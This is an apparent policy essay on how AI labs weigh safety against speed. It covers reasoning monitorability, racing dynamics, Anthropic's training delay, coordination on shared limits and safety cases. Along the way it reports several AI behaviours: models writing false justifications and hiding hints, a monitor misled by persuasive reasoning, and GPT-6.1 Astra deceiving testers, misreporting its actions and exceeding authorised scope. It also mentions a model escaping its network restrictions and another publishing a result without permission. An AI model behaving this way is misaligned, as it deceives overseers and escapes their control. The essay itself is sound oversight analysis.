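Some researchers think the readable reasoning that labs are trying to preserve never reliably showed how models reach their answers. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers and looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often made up false justifications. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts these tests and a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that Anthropic's method would have rejected counted as faithful under other measures.

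A monitor only needs text that makes misbehaviour easier to spot, not a complete account of the model's thinking. If a model revealed its plan at any given step only a quarter of the time, and each step were independent, it would reveal the plan at least once in ten steps about 94% of the time. Long tasks also tend to require more writing. Baker's result supports this view, since a weak monitor did much better with imperfect reasoning than without it.

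But a model that leaves something out from habit will probably leave it out at all ten steps. The reply also depends on the assumption that extra text can't make a monitor worse, and there is now evidence that it can. Exame reports a simulation in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. A persuasive explanation in the reasoning may have led it to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged. AISI raised the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of cases or an explanation for the result.

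A lab could guard against this by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning together, and investigating whenever either raises an alarm. The lab would still benefit from the information in the reasoning, but the reasoning could not override an alarm based on the actions.

### What a research lead gives up, and for how long

Suppose a team has a looped design that matches the lab's current model with half the computing power. If the research lead turns it down, the lab falls behind by the time it would take to double its effective computing power some other way. If, for illustration, more chips and better methods together multiply that power by ten each year, the delay is 3.6 months. At the top of Kahn's range, a 90% saving in computing power is a factor of ten, so the delay would be a year.

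Baker's figures give a rough idea of how much monitoring ability the lab keeps in exchange. Of 100 violations, a monitor that reads the reasoning misses 5 and one that sees only actions misses 40. The team might argue, as OpenAI did with Astra, that the new model is better aligned and misbehaves half as often. It would then commit 50 violations, and the actions-only monitor would miss 20, four times as many as before. Halving misbehaviour would make up for worse monitoring only if the miss rate rose from 5% to no more than 10%.

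These are extreme cases, because a design with limited looping leaves most of the reasoning in words. So the lead needs figures for the actual design, preferably before the lab commits to a large run. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing how much a change improves a model when it can't write out its reasoning with how much it improves the model overall. For example, if past improvements of 10 points overall brought 4 points without written reasoning, and the new design brings 10 and 9, most of its benefit comes from reasoning that nobody can read. A small prototype can show this, but it may miss control over reasoning that appears only after heavy reinforcement learning.

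It is hardest to estimate how long the benefit will last. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* forecasts that within a year, reasoning monitors will very probably be unable to do what labs now use them for. If so, turning down the looped design gives a lab at most a year of better detection. That still seems worth a delay of 3.6 months, but not a delay of twelve unless the lab uses the year well. It could check other monitoring methods against the readable reasoning while it develops them, such as the probes of internal activity that OpenAI has added to its monitoring, according to Business Today. Once the reasoning is unreadable, it will be harder for the lab to tell whether the probes work.

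Accepting the design is also harder to reverse than it looks. Labs train new models partly on the output of old ones, and Redwood's reviewer worried that later models could inherit unmonitorable reasoning that way. If a lab used a method that made reasoning less readable for one generation, planning to drop it in the next, it might also have to exclude that generation's output from its training data.

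The other choices require a lab to give up much less. If it keeps graders away from the reasoning, it loses only the gains it might have made by penalising bad thoughts, and Baker's team showed that such penalties can end up teaching a model to hide those thoughts. Repairing a faulty grader improves both the model and its reasoning. A lab can also stop compression partway, and work by Anwar and colleagues suggests that it can then keep most of the savings and recover some of the lost information. A research lead who has adopted all of these protections is in a much better position to argue about the one that requires a larger sacrifice.

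## What a single lab's restraint achieves when rivals continue

Colleagues will tell a research lead who turns down a faster design that a rival will build it anyway. Several labs work on the same capabilities with similar methods, so a capability that one declines will probably appear at another within months, and the danger will be much the same. The lab that held back will have less revenue, fewer researchers who want to work at the frontier, and less influence over what happens next. If the labs most worried about safety hold back, less careful labs will also be the first to develop the capability. Amodei makes a version of this argument about countries when he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

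### How much time a delay buys

Suppose a lab would reach a capability *L* weeks before its nearest rival, but it holds back for *d* weeks and the rival's schedule doesn't change. The capability then appears in the world later by *d* weeks or *L* weeks, whichever is smaller. With a 9-week lead, holding back for 6 weeks delays the capability by 6 weeks. Holding back for 20 weeks delays it by only 9, because the rival then reaches it, and the other 11 weeks change only which labs have it. If the lab is already behind, holding back doesn't delay the capability's arrival.

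A leading lab can postpone a capability's arrival by delaying its own work, but only until a rival catches up. Each delay also uses up some of the lead. A 6-week delay reduces a 9-week lead to 3 weeks, so a second 6-week delay would postpone the next capability's arrival by only 3 weeks unless the lab had pulled ahead again. A lab with a small lead should save it for the model it is least ready to handle.

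Labs rarely know their lead, *L*, because their rivals keep unreleased models secret. Suppose a lab thinks its lead is equally likely to be 0, 3, 6 or 12 weeks. A 6-week delay then gains 3.75 weeks on average, and a 20-week delay gains 5.25, only 1.5 weeks more.

The calculation counts only when the capability first appears, but the risk of accidents also depends on how many labs have it. Suppose each lab with the capability has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious accident, such as agents escaping from a test environment. A lab that is behind its rivals and delays acquiring the capability by three months doesn't change the date it first appears, but does avoid a roughly 6% chance of causing an accident itself.

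### Copying, imitation and lost ground

A rival's timeline depends partly on the leader's, because labs learn from one another's papers, products and former staff. When an OpenAI model published its NanoGPT result without permission, six record-setting entries soon cited it. Suppose a rival normally follows nine weeks behind the leader but would need 30 weeks without the leader's example. If the leader delays by 20 weeks, it gains the full 20 weeks, because the rival has nothing to copy in the meantime. The observed gap can therefore understate how much time a leader could gain by waiting. A lab that delays its model but publishes the method loses most of this advantage.

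A rival may also imitate the restraint. If it holds back for *m* weeks, the most time the leader can gain rises from the length of its lead, *L*, to *L* + *m*. With a 9-week lead and a rival that waits 5 weeks, a 20-week delay gains 14 weeks. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on something like this. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

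There is better evidence that labs copy each other's safety practices when doing so requires little sacrifice than when it requires a lot. After Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November, when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke about AI's dangers. None of these other leaders' statements listed in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, announced a delay at the speaker's own company.

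Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field, but he says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to stay ahead itself, and he considers the safety standard it is pulling them toward badly inadequate. If the footnote is right, a lab that falls a few weeks behind loses only some of its influence, which weakens one of the main reasons for refusing to slow down.

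The commercial loss is real but hard to measure. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors before its listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic nonetheless completed the largest initial public offering on record in November. The four-month delay clearly didn't ruin the company, but one company's experience in a booming market can't show that restraint costs little.

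### What the racing model adds

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how much caution competing teams would choose. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level.

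A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of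 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 supports complete safety.

In this model, a team can be more cautious when it has a larger lead or less hostile rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that it increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that discovers it is only just ahead has a reason to cut corners.

The model can't show whether a careful lab should stay in the race. All its teams have the same preferences and differ only in capability, so it has no careful team whose withdrawal would leave the field to careless ones. It also has one finish line and one winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once, which leaves out imitation and agreements. It assumes caution always makes a team slower, but training an AI system to remember its instructions makes it both safer and better at long tasks.

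### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has decided to move pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

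Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. According to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that this work would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. If it recovered two weeks of a six-week delay, the real delay would be four. Profile also reports that Anthropic has moved staff to safety work, has built isolated computing environments that shut off access to the models' weights, and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own.

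Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether the delay gave the world more time depends on whether Anthropic was ahead. If it led by three months, it gave up almost half its lead, and the next level of capability will arrive up to six weeks later. If it was level with Google or OpenAI, it fell six weeks behind, and the capability will arrive when it would have anyway.

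The rivals were close. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz described the feedback on Neon as remarkably positive and noted that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. These models were in training long before Amodei announced his delay, so their release wasn't a response to it. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an unreleased model that scores better than GPT-6.2, which suggests that OpenAI had pretrained its next model before Anthropic started on its own. The delay probably postponed the first arrival by much less than six weeks, and perhaps not at all.

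Better security is worth having whether or not rivals continue. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model as soon as the lab does, so the lab has no lead over a thief. Putting security for the weights in place before training starts protects whatever lead Anthropic has and narrows the gap between the new model and its safeguards.

### Too small, or too convenient

Häggström criticizes the waits between models more than the pretraining delay. Anthropic adopted only 14 days of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law, and Häggström infers from this that it won't accept the longer wait without guarantees from its competitors. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

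The arithmetic partly supports him. A 75-day wait would lengthen the current cycle by about five weeks, slightly less than the delay Anthropic accepted for pretraining. Anthropic could therefore accept the longer wait for at least one generation without anyone else's agreement. But the wait would recur with every model, and after two or three the company would probably have no lead left.

Häggström wants labs to go further and stop altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes this position, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. If it does, he wants the companies and employees who care about alignment to still be building AI. Mowshowitz replies that people who may be building something that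 kills everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that quitting a lab while raising the alarm obviously works.

Much of this dispute is about *m*, how much restraint one lab's stop would produce in others. If a leading lab shut down and its rivals carried on, the delay would be a few weeks. If the shock pushed governments to act, the delay could be years. No leading lab has tried shutting down, so both sides are guessing at the value of *m*.

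Other critics think the delay serves Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The delay became evidence of responsibility only after the listing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company kept shipping products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. In September, the analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's "safety credibility".

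A delay made for selfish reasons still moves the training date. The prospectus is good evidence that this delay happened, since a false statement there carries legal risk. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next. A lab that earns praise and a higher share price for a six-week delay has little reason to accept a 26-week one. On the other hand, if investors barely punish restraint, labs have a weaker excuse for avoiding it.

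### What an agreement would change

If several labs hold back together, the relevant lead is the one over the nearest lab outside the agreement. In the table, the 9-week and 16-week gaps are invented, and the 26-week gap is the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

| Who holds back | Gap to the nearest lab outside | 6-week delay buys | 20-week delay buys | 40-week delay buys |
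|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading lab alone | 9 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 | 9 |
| The top three labs | 16 weeks | 6 weeks | 16 | 16 |
| All American labs | 26 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 | 26 |
| Every lab | No lab outside | 6 weeks | 20 | 40 |

For a 6-week delay, the agreement gives the world no extra time and only keeps the leading lab from losing ground. Agreements matter for long delays, and the nearest lab that refuses to join limits how much time they can add.

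In his September essay, Amodei said that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to advance alignment. By his figures on China, American labs acting alone could gain 6 to 12 months at most. To get two years, they would need Chinese labs to join them or fall further behind. Amodei proposes pursuing both, through talks with China and continued export controls.

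In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many signed and why both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

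Amodei's September plan separates steps one company can take alone from those that need other companies' cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress require cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and he warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. One obstacle is that antitrust law could treat an agreement among big companies to restrict output as a cartel, as The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* points out. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is probably right about each lab adopting the same safety practices, but a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models is legally riskier.

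Pachocki made the most specific proposal on 22 November. He wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also wants labs to agree on how to test models of this strength, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses one.

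A common limit, unlike a common delay, can erase the leader's lead because labs reach the limit on different dates. Suppose the leader reaches it nine weeks before its rival, and researchers reach the milestone for lifting it 30 weeks after the leader stops. The leader waits 30 weeks and the rival 21, so they restart level and the leader has given up the most. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that are exactly level have no lead to give up for the sake of caution, so the restart could be more dangerous than the race before it. Pachocki hopes the first limit will lead to a series of them, and the model is a reason for labs to agree on the second before they lift the first.

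Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors where the company stands. Under the model, this could make a race worse if no agreement follows. But labs can't check compliance with a shared limit without such figures, so one lab had to publish first.

The proposal lacks most of what a binding rule would need. Pachocki set no first limit and no date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he didn't settle what the milestone is, how labs would measure it or who would verify it. A limit on perplexity alone would leave labs free to keep improving models after pretraining.

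### Who has agreed

No lab had publicly accepted a specific common limit by early December 2026. The table shows the positions companies and officials had taken by then.

| | Slowing down together | Pachocki's common limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In favour | Proposed them, with Altman's support |
| Anthropic | In favour, preferably through law | No commitment; prefers tests of capability |
| Google DeepMind | Co-founder Demis Hassabis supports the direction | No commitment; some of its researchers doubt the measure |
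| Microsoft AI | Wants regulation | No commitment; its chief says labs' scores aren't comparable |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk supports the direction | No commitment |
| Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | No commitment |
| White House | Against new rules | No reported position |

OpenAI says it has talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own perplexity scores. He noted that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative measure.

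Meta is the clearest holdout among the big American labs. Zuckerberg said in September that each company is responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). In November Alexandr Wang warned that people would struggle to keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" but proposed no specific changes, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos de la IA* (2026).

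When users questioned his part in the race, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months. He also said Zuckerberg had asked all the labs, including Meta's own, to spend most of their computing power on serving users and customers instead of on models that improve themselves. This change in research priorities would slow automated AI research considerably if labs adopted it. It would also suit Meta, which has billions of users, and Meta hasn't said how anyone would check that labs were complying.

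President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" that helps China. In September he and several tech companies signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary. His administration has also set up a line to China for reporting AI incidents. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only big firms can afford. His point about costs is fair for audits and paperwork, but it applies much less to a waiting period for frontier models, which small companies don't build. Without government support, the labs have to rely on whatever coordination antitrust law already allows.

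### Choices that need no agreement

Rivals' choices matter most when a lab holds back to keep a capability from existing, and much less when it wants to make its own models safer. A lab that trains without live internet access, secures its weights or fixes a faulty grader reduces the danger from its own models immediately, even if its rivals do none of these things.

Keeping models' reasoning readable is one of these choices. Suppose four labs each account for a quarter of the danger from undetected misbehaviour, and one of them halves its share by keeping its models' reasoning readable. The total falls by an eighth, whether that lab is ahead of its rivals or behind them. Keeping all frontier models monitorable may need the industry-wide commitment that both sides of OpenAI's firing dispute called for, but no lab has to wait for that commitment to reduce its own share of the danger.

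An agreement among labs would still make it easier to keep the protections that put a lab at a disadvantage. Hiding reasoning from graders barely slows a lab down, so it has no good reason to wait for others. Turning down a looped architecture could set it back several months, and some customers would move to rivals whose models are harder to monitor, which would cancel part of the safety gain. A lab can keep the readable design while its lead lasts and use the time to press for a common rule.

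Long waits between models and caps on the scale of pretraining depend much more on other labs. A leading lab can adopt either measure alone for as long as its lead lasts, but going longer requires rivals to join. A decision not to automate AI research also depends on other labs. A lab that declines avoids the risk of its own automated systems escaping or going wrong, but it can't stop a rival from using automation to overtake it.

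## Making a research decision hold and checking it from outside

Even a limit that needs no agreement from rivals can fail inside the lab that adopted it. For example, a research head might decide in March that the next model will train only on tasks of up to four hours, because the lab's monitors miss too much on longer ones. In May, a product team might ask for eight-hour tasks to fix a problem customers keep reporting. By July, the research head could have changed jobs, leaving nobody sure whether the limit was meant for safety or to save compute.

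### What turns a preference into a commitment

The research head could have written down the decision and its reasons. From a note such as "four hours, because the monitor caught only 60% of planted violations on longer tasks", a successor can see what would have to change before the limit is lifted. Without the reason, the successor has to guess why the limit exists, and the team that wants longer tasks will suggest an explanation that favors lifting it.

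Someone also has to be responsible for the limit, including when a team breaks it. OpenAI never announced who would keep track of the computing power it promised to its Superalignment team, and the team's leaders argued for chips with executives who had other uses for them. One named person should have this responsibility, because committee members can each assume that somebody else is watching.

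The decision needs a condition for lifting the limit. A date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not the lab is ready. A test result is a better guide to readiness, but the people running the test may want the limit lifted. The lab can require both, for example by keeping tasks at four hours until at least September, and longer if the monitor can't yet catch 95% of planted violations on eight-hour tasks that the monitor's builders haven't seen.

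When a team asks to go past the limit before then, somebody must be able to refuse, and that person's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the team. The owner should record every exception granted. If ten teams work under the limit and each has a 10% chance of getting an exception every month, the lab will grant about six in six months on average, and the chance that it grants none is about 0.2%. Each exception may be reasonable, but without a list, nobody will notice that the lab has stopped applying the limit.

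### Three instruments

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried different ways to bind themselves. The table lists OpenAI's safety cases separately from the stage reviews the company described two months later.

| | What triggers it | Who can reverse it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training (September 2026) | A plan to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run | Any of several senior reviewers can refuse the run; the chief executive could presumably overrule them | Whether a run that someone has already proposed goes ahead |
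| OpenAI's stage reviews (November 2026) | A model is ready to move from research to internal use, or from there to release | Management, under the oversight of a board committee | Where a trained model may go |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Poor results in tests before release | Management | Release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Inadequate safeguards at a time when the company has a significant lead | Anthropic, by rewriting the policy | Development, but only when the company is ahead |

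### Safety cases and stage reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational rules and the investigation of incidents. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese report, describes some of the operational rules. Several senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and each should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

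A recent incident had shown OpenAI why it needed that last rule. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The performance reviews are a more doubtful idea because they give run leaders a reason to classify an incident as minor, as well as a personal reason to care about safety. Someone else should classify the incidents.

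The individual veto is the strongest part of the proposal. Suppose each of three reviewers, judging independently, would refuse a dangerous run half the time. If any one of them can block the run, the lab stops seven in eight dangerous runs, compared with half under majority voting. The veto also stops more harmless runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses one harmless run in ten, the lab will block 27% of them, which an impatient company may find hard to accept.

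The reviewers at OpenAI probably won't judge independently. They will read the same document, and two of the three posts that Yang lists belong to people who run research. The head of safety also reports to a research executive. In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and its safety teams now report to Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the research chief, defended the change by saying that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. He has a point, because a reviewer outside the research organisation might hear about a run too late to matter. But a safety head who vetoes a run may have to explain the veto to the executive who wanted the run, so a direct line to the board's Safety and Security Committee would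 help.

OpenAI has also started to build the requirement into its computer systems. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), researchers must link every research job that involves agents generating output to an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID from a central service called Control Room, and the software that runs the models checks that ID before producing anything. If Control Room fails, all the jobs stop getting output. This requirement is much harder to forget than a rule in a policy document, and it applies to small experiments as well as the largest training runs.

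The safety case is the instrument that comes closest to addressing the choice of research, but it covers only whether a job is safe to run. If the sandbox was strong, a team could write a sound safety case for an experiment that makes models able to work alone for a month, and the lab would then have a method for making such models.

The stage reviews begin later. In its November post, OpenAI said it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once staff start using the model. Internal use is a large step because, according to IThome, employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that the board's committee oversees them. A firmer rule would specify which determinations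 the group must see.

### Whether a safety case can reach the choice of research

Engineers have used formal safety cases since Britain's nuclear industry introduced them in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. In other industries, developers start the case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about cases for deployment, in which a developer tests a finished model and argues that the tests found nothing dangerous.

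Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing what happens when a bird hits it is only one check among many. They want AI developers to document similar decisions. For example, developers would record whether managers considered, before development, the harm a new architecture might do if it performed better but made a model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI faced this kind of choice with the looped design it reportedly used in Astra. If a safety case begins with a proposed training run, the lab has already invested in the design.

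The paper also argues against splitting the argument into separate parts, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the steps of development affect one another. This is a fair warning about reviewing each stage separately. Suppose a faulty grader teaches a model to leave things out of its written reasoning during reinforcement learning. The research-stage reviewers approve the model because the sandbox contained it. The reviewers for internal use then approve it because a monitor reads its reasoning, and they don't know that the earlier training made the monitor less reliable. A single document that included every assumption from earlier stages would give them a chance to notice.

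The aircraft comparison is limited because engineers choose most of an engine's properties, whereas a pretraining team can't list the abilities its model will have. OpenAI gave a similar reason for calling safety cases an aspiration, writing that new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A safety case written before pretraining would therefore have large gaps. The gaps could still be useful, because the team would have to write down which abilities it couldn't rule out, when it would test for them and what result would make it stop.

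The idea also appears in the AI literature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) says developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts design and training as development. The obstacle is partly the amount of work. OpenAI's research leaders were ranking roughly 300 projects in 2025, too many for a full safety case each. A one-page record of hazards might take two hours per project, or 600 hours for all 300, which is 15 weeks of one person's time. The lab could expand that page into a full safety case if the project received a large share of chips.

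A lab that adopts all this may still produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that exist to approve decisions already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds. He argues that they are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

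Other AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Paying one person to argue against a run still seems worth trying at an AI lab under commercial pressure, because plenty of people there will argue for it.

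### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September, the day it published its proposal for safety cases, that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

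Along with these faults, the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. Training for persistence creates this problem, and here it showed up at the end of development. OpenAI could have caught it earlier with a rule that a gain in persistence doesn't count if scope violations rise with it. The training team would then have seen the trade-off while it could still change the rewards.

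OpenAI gave up a product launch that it had been working towards, which is good evidence that its release standard can stop a launch but much weaker evidence about its research priorities. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, and that the work could be used in later versions of GPT-6. By early December the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Jain also said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower one for models that only its staff use.

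OpenAI also published no condition for reversing the decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports a score that would have met it. OpenAI's managers set the bar and judged the model against it, so they could have changed the bar or their judgment. Under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, they could also have overruled their safety advisers and released the model, though the board's committee could still have stopped them.

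### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once applied well before the decision to release a model. The company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do, and other labs adopted similar language. Such a pledge could have governed research, because a lab that expects to hit the limit has a reason to work on safeguards first.

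Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company can rewrite such a promise if it decides that keeping it would harm its position, even when no dangerous model has appeared.

The new condition makes some sense, because a lab with no lead can't delay a capability's arrival by stopping. But it gives too little weight to the accidents the lab would avoid by not having the model. Outsiders also can't check whether the condition holds, and a company that would rather not pause can always find a reason to think its lead is small.

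Anthropic had changed a commitment before. In September 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. That revision had dropped the promise seven months before the release, and Anthropic had documented the change in a marked-up file linked from its website. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these were general, and the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised.

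The Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both thought the model behind the Hugging Face attack already appeared to meet the "Critical" standard. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI has said it is applying tougher safeguards. Anyone can test this once it is published by checking whether a model that was "Critical" under the old wording still is, and what OpenAI must then do.

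A written policy also predicts less about a lab's behaviour than one might expect. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of that month it was pausing some higher-risk reinforcement learning, and in November it delayed pretraining. Anthropic has shown more restraint in 2026 than its policy seems to require, and it can drop that restraint without breaking any promise.

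### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Outsiders who want to know whether a lab keeps such decisions increasingly depend on embedded assessors, who work inside the company with access to its systems. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try this from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this.

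On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR already tested frontier models. Transluce is a research lab that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal computations. The table draws on the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
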